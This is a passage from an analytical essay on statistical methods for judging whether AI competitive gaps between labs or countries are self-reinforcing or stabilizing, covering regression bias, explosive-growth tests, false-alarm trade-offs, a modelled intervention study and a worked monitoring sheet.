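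Economists often remove common shocks by subtracting each year's average across all pairs. Because these pairs share a leader, that would remove the leader from the data, and the regression would measure whether the followers were converging with one another. Pairs with different leaders, such as the leading and trailing suppliers in several national markets, would avoid the problem. Adding pairs does not remove all of the short-sample bias. If each pair has its own outside advantage and ten years of data, a true φ of 0.87 is still estimated at about 0.63.

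### A test for explosive growth

Economists who look for stock market bubbles also want to know whether a series grows in proportion to its own size. Phillips, Shi and Yu (2013), in *Testing for Multiple Bubbles 1*, designed a test for series that may be explosive in some periods and not in others. Applied to a gap, it has four steps:

1. Choose a minimum window, such as 40 months.
2. In every stretch of data at least that long, regress the change in the gap on the gap's level, and divide the slope by its standard error.
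3. Take the largest of these ratios.
4. Compare it with the largest ratios from simulated random walks, in which changes don't depend on the level at all.

With a minimum window of 40, the ratio has to exceed 1.48 for 100 observations, or 2.21 for 400, to be in the top 5% of ratios from random walks. The threshold is higher for 400 observations because searching more windows turns up more high ratios by chance.

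The flexible windows matter because one bubble can hide the next. After a bubble collapses, the series as a whole appears to return to normal, and a regression that includes the collapse will give a slope below 1 even while a new bubble is growing. An earlier version of the test, which always started from the first observation, detected only two bubbles in American stock prices from 1871 to 2010 and missed the crisis of 2007–2008. The new version detected all the well-known bubbles.

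AI data series are still too short for this test. Monthly figures from the start of 2023 to the end of 2026 give 48 observations, compared with 1,680 in the stock market study. The test's critical values also come from simulated random walks with almost no trend. An outside advantage can widen a gap steadily for years, so the analyst would have to simulate new critical values from random walks with such a trend. Even a correct detection wouldn't identify the cause. Phillips and colleagues note that changing fundamentals can make prices grow explosively for a while, and a growing outside advantage could do the same to a gap.

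### How a reading goes wrong

An outside shock can look like feedback. Suppose a gap with a λ of −0.14 has rested at 0.7 for several years when a new export control raises the leader's outside advantage from 0.098 to 0.2 a year. The gap starts to grow toward a new resting size of 1.43. With ten yearly readings, six of them after the change, and no noise, the regression gives a slope of 1.09. That implies a λ of +0.08, so a stabilizing gap looks like a runaway one. If the analyst adds a variable that marks the years after the control began, the slope returns to the correct 0.87. This correction requires knowing when the change began, which is easy for an export control but harder for a gradual shift, such as the purchases of failing rivals that Wheeler expects after a market bust.

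A change in λ partway through the data can produce the opposite error. Suppose a gap of 1.4 shrinks for five years with a λ of −0.14. Then a chip shortage ends, and λ is +0.1 for the next five years. A regression on all ten years gives a slope of 0.65, or a λ of −0.44. The gap appears to be closing three times as fast as it ever did, even though it grew for the second half of the period.

Growth that all competitors share cancels out when you measure the gap between them, but it still raises an indicator that tracks only the leader. AI companies' safety policies contain several such indicators. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) compares these policies and proposes a common trigger, which is a model that makes AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the expected rate of progress, if automated research is a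 plausible cause. Both are sensible warnings of acceleration, but if every lab doubled its pace in the same quarter, the change could meet Anthropic's threshold without making the gaps in capability grow any faster in proportion to their size.

Companies and governments have reasons to skew the figures they report. A lab benefits from looking far ahead of its rivals when it is raising money, but may want to look close to them when dealing with a competition regulator. A government under export controls may prefer to understate its chip stock, or to overstate it to show that the controls have failed. These incentives get stronger when a rule depends on the figure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* points out that a company could delay a model's release because of a threshold. The usual defense is to pair each figure a company reports with one it doesn't control, such as a data center's power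 use with satellite images of its cooling equipment, or scores on public benchmarks with scores on private ones.

### Add, multiply or describe

The simplest way to combine indicators is a composite score. The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would combine several dimensions of power, including an actor's resources and its means of influencing others. Experts would choose the measures through several rounds of surveys. An index like this could show the public how unequal control of AI has become, but because it adds up levels, it can't show whether the gap is runaway or stable.

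Averaging feedback indicators into a composite would still hide a single link weak enough to stop the loop, because the feedbacks multiply. Suppose λx is −0.4 and λz is −0.3, so with plentiful hardware the lead runs away if βρ exceeds 0.12. If β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.9, their product is 0.09 and the lead stabilizes. If both are 0.5, their product is 0.25 and the lead runs away. The average of β and ρ is 0.5 in both cases.

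A model-based reading compares the ratio βρ ÷ (λxλz) with a threshold of 1, but the errors in the four estimates compound. If each estimate is known to within a factor of two, with independent errors, the ratio is known to within a factor of four. In Sytsma's "stable gap" example with plentiful hardware, the ratio is 3.6, so the range runs from 0.9 to 14 and the chance of being above the threshold is about 96%. With a ratio of 1.5, that chance would be only about 72%.

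This calculation assumes that λx is negative. Since a positive λx is enough for a runaway regime, the overall chance is

P(runaway) = P(λx > 0) + P(λx < 0) × P(loop above its threshold, given λx < 0)

If there is a 10% chance that λx is positive, and a 30% chance that the loop is strong enough when it is not, the total probability is 37%. Writing out the terms also makes disagreements easier to locate. Two analysts who both say 37% may have different reasons, and would then want different measurements next.

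Scenarios are a third approach, and they don't need numbers. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, December 2026) describes four futures for the AI market, depending on how interchangeable models become and how much capital it takes to build a competitive one.

| Future | Models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who is well placed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Makers of applications |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure |
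| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialist fields | Little | Firms with proprietary data in their own industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The leading labs and technology giants |

Scenarios help identify which observations are worth collecting. Gahntz finds that chip and compute providers win in all four futures, so record profits at Nvidia don't favor any one of them. He also argues that only Big AI would justify the leading labs' valuations. High valuations therefore show which future investors expect, but not whether they are right. Better evidence would be how much more customers will pay for the best model than for the second best, and whether that premium lasts after a rival catches up.

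But both of his conditions describe the market at a single point in time. If models are interchangeable and expensive, a handful of companies could keep pace with one another, and they might or might not pull away from everyone else. To bear on λ, the conditions would have to change because of the lead itself. That happens in Gahntz's Big AI future, where each generation of models needs more compute, proprietary data and capital than the last, and the leading companies have the most of all three.

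### Nordhaus's tests and their successors

Economists have already tried to monitor a possible change of regime caused by AI. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked whether information technology was about to make economic growth accelerate without limit. He proposed six signs:

- Capital replaces labor easily.
- Productivity growth rises.
- Capital's share of income rises.
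- Capital grows faster than output.
- Computers and software become a larger part of capital.
- More productivity growth goes unrecorded in official accounts.

He concluded that a singularity was not near.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* updates the exercise every month. The lab kept three of the six signs. It dropped two because they were too hard to measure regularly, and a third, capital relative to output, because it could move in either direction. The ratio could rise if companies accumulate machines before the machines raise output much, and fall in a fully automated economy, where each unit of capital would probably produce more and more. The lab tracks the remaining three signs with five indicators and adds seven other indicators, including real interest rates and electricity generation.

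Its method is worth copying because it fixes the cut-offs in advance. For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had flattened in 2010. A reading above 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between 80% and 95% counts as mild evidence. A reading in the lowest 20% counts as contradictory evidence, and anything else is neutral.

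On 1 July 2026, two of the twelve indicators showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The six with at least mild evidence exceed the two or three expected by chance if nothing had changed, but several indicators measure nearly the same thing, such as the share of software in different kinds of capital. The simulations also hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator that keeps rising as it did before 2010 will eventually count as evidence. Both strong results, for capital's share of income and for software and research as a share of capital, continue long upward trends. The lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation.

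These tests are about growth, which all countries and companies could share, so they don't provide direct evidence about λ. Monitoring gaps would also require a different baseline. If a gap has been widening by 0.07 a year because of a steady outside advantage, continued widening at that rate should count as neutral, and only widening that gets faster as the gap grows should count as evidence of a runaway regime.

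### False alarms and delay

An alarm sensitive enough to give early warnings also gives many false ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured this trade-off for a method that combines many benchmarks into one scale and looks for a doubling in the pace of progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, the method detected a real doubling within two or three months. But when progress hadn't accelerated, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. Detection was also slower when only a quarter of the models sped up, a case more relevant to measuring a gap. On real data, the method found that progress sped up 1.95-fold in April 2024, just below its threshold of 2.

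Suppose there is a 10% chance that an acceleration is under way, and the detector never misses one but has a 38% false-alarm rate. After an alarm, the chance is 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. If a second, independent detector with the same error rate also raises an alarm, the chance rises to 43%, and after a third to 67%. Detectors that use the same benchmarks aren't independent, so a second one would add much less. Waiting for the alarm to last, as the three-month rule in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* requires, also reduces false alarms, but it delays the conclusion by three months.

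Gathering enough evidence takes much longer for a gap. Suppose a monitor tracks twenty followers of one leader, starts with a 20% chance that a twofold gap is in a runaway regime with λ = +0.1, and otherwise expects λ = −0.14. Even if the monitor knows all the outside advantages, each year of data multiplies the odds in favor of the correct regime by only about 1.5 on average.

| Confidence the monitor waits for | Odds must rise | Years of data | Size of a runaway lead by then |
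|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4-fold | 3.5 | 2.7 times |
| 80% | 16-fold | 7 | 4.1 times |
| 95% | 76-fold | 11 | 8 times |

The evidence would therefore meet researchers' usual standard of proof only after the lead had quadrupled. How much that delay matters depends on whether anything could still be done about the lead by then.

### Intervention at a fivefold gap

Sytsma tests this in his RAND model. He takes the runs in which the leader's income eventually reached 100 times the follower's and stops each when the ratio first passes five. The follower then intervenes and keeps the intervention in place until year 20.

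He compares two packages. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and ability to build more capacity. The medium version cuts β and μ by 20%, makes hardware shortages limit deployment more, and lowers λx by 0.04 and λh by 0.02. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and similar measures to limit how widely other countries adopt the leader's AI. Its medium version cuts ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λz by 0.02. For both packages, the changes are half as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version. The table shows how often each package kept the income ratio below 100 until year 20.

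| Package | Whether research is self-accelerating (λx above 0) | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | No | 30.1% | 67.5% | 92.8% |
| Denial | Yes | 3.0% | 6.2% | 11.5% |
| Containment | No | 9.6% | 14.5% | 19.3% |
| Containment | Yes | 0.3% | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Strong denial prevented the 100-fold gap in 93% of cases without self-accelerating research and in 12% of cases with it. In the self-accelerating cases where the gap still reached 100-fold, denial delayed it by little more than a year.

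These results are about a model, and Sytsma doesn't recommend any policy. The 93% comes from only about 80 runs. The 12% depends heavily on how large he made the intervention. Strong denial lowers λx by 0.06, so it can make λx negative only if λx started below 0.06, as it does in about one in eight draws from the positive part of his range. A stronger package, if one exists, would have done better. He also leaves out how rivals would respond, including any military or political reaction.

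The exercise includes no false alarms either, because he selected only runs he already knew would reach 100-fold. A real follower at a fivefold gap wouldn't know whether the gap was about to level off. It might lose trade and make its rival more hostile by intervening to stop a gap that would have leveled off anyway.

Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts. His results support this most strongly when research is self-accelerating. In those runs, strong denial worked about 25% of the time if it began early, twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Without self-accelerating research, strong denial worked about equally well across a range of early starting points, and the strength of the package mattered a great deal. How much a follower loses by waiting therefore depends on the sign of λx, the parameter a monitor is least likely to know.

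The point at which an intervention is worth its cost can be written as

P(runaway) > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + benefit of acting when the alarm is true)

The benefit here is measured after subtracting the cost of the intervention. If it is four times the loss from a false alarm, the probability needed to justify acting is 20%. If waiting halves the benefit, that threshold rises to 33%, so a follower that waits needs stronger evidence before acting. Inexpensive responses, such as measuring more often or asking labs to record when their internal models were ready, could be justified by a probability of a few percent.

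### A worked monitoring sheet

A monitoring sheet should list in advance which reading would change the verdict. That reading depends on the others, because the verdict depends on all the parameters combined. The values below are invented for two labs during a chip shortage. The last column shows the value at which the gap would switch from stabilizing to runaway if nothing else changed.

| What to measure | Parameter | How often | Example reading | Reading that would change the verdict |
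|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much of a leader's jump remains, on private benchmarks | λx | 6 and 12 months after each jump | −0.30 | Above −0.07 |
| Value of additional user data, in a training experiment | β | Once per model generation | 0.07 | Above 0.30 |
| Growth in the compute gap after a rise in the income gap | μ | Yearly | 0.20 | Above 0.32 |
| How fast a compute lead fades after a surge in building | λh | Yearly | −0.40 | Above −0.25 |
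| Prices of new chip rentals, and waiting times | Whether hardware binds | Monthly | Shortage | Shortage over for two quarters |
| Shift in use after a developer's model takes the lead | ρ | After each major release | 0.80 | None during the shortage |
| How fast differences in use close at equal capability | λz | Yearly | −0.15 | None during the shortage |

During the shortage, the total feedback on the technology gap is −0.30 + 0.07 × 0.20 ÷ (0.40 − 0.20) = −0.23, which is stabilizing by a wide margin. It would still be stabilizing if the true β were four times the estimate, so there would be little reason to spend more money on measuring β precisely.

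If the shortage ended, the total would become −0.30 + 0.07 × 0.80 ÷ 0.15 = +0.07, and the verdict would switch to runaway, but by a thin margin. The ratio of βρ to λxλz is 1.24, and if each of the four parameters is known only to within a factor of two, there is about a 62% chance that the true ratio is above 1. The gap would be stabilizing if ρ were below 0.64 or λz below −0.19. Better estimates of ρ and λz, which don't matter during the shortage, would then be the most valuable data to collect. The monitor should begin measuring them while the shortage lasts, since they take a year or more to estimate.

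Other gaps need their own rows, because each quantity has its own λ. For these, the starting verdict is undecided.

| Gap | What to measure | Parameter | How often | Reading that would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute, between firms | Growth against initial size, for at least 20 companies | b, an estimate of λ | Yearly | The whole 95% interval above zero (runaway) or below it (stabilizing) |
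| Compute bought from revenue | Revenue per unit of compute, and reinvestment share, by size of company | ε + η | Yearly, and after each delayed data center | Clearly above 1 (runaway) or below 1 (stabilizing) |
| Income, between countries | Adoption lags where relative wages have fallen | Part of λ | Yearly | Lags that lengthen as wages fall further behind (toward runaway) |
| Wealth, between households | Returns on inherited fortunes of different sizes | Part of λ | Yearly | Returns that rise with size in both good and bad years for AI shares (toward runaway) |
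| All of them | Dates of export controls, subsidies, takeovers and changes in method | Outside advantages | As they happen | None |

If the rows were independent, about a dozen of them with a 5% false alarm rate each would have a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm a year. A single reading past its cut-off should therefore prompt a second measurement from a different source before the verdict changes. The last row never changes the verdict by itself, but it determines which years belong in the same regression.
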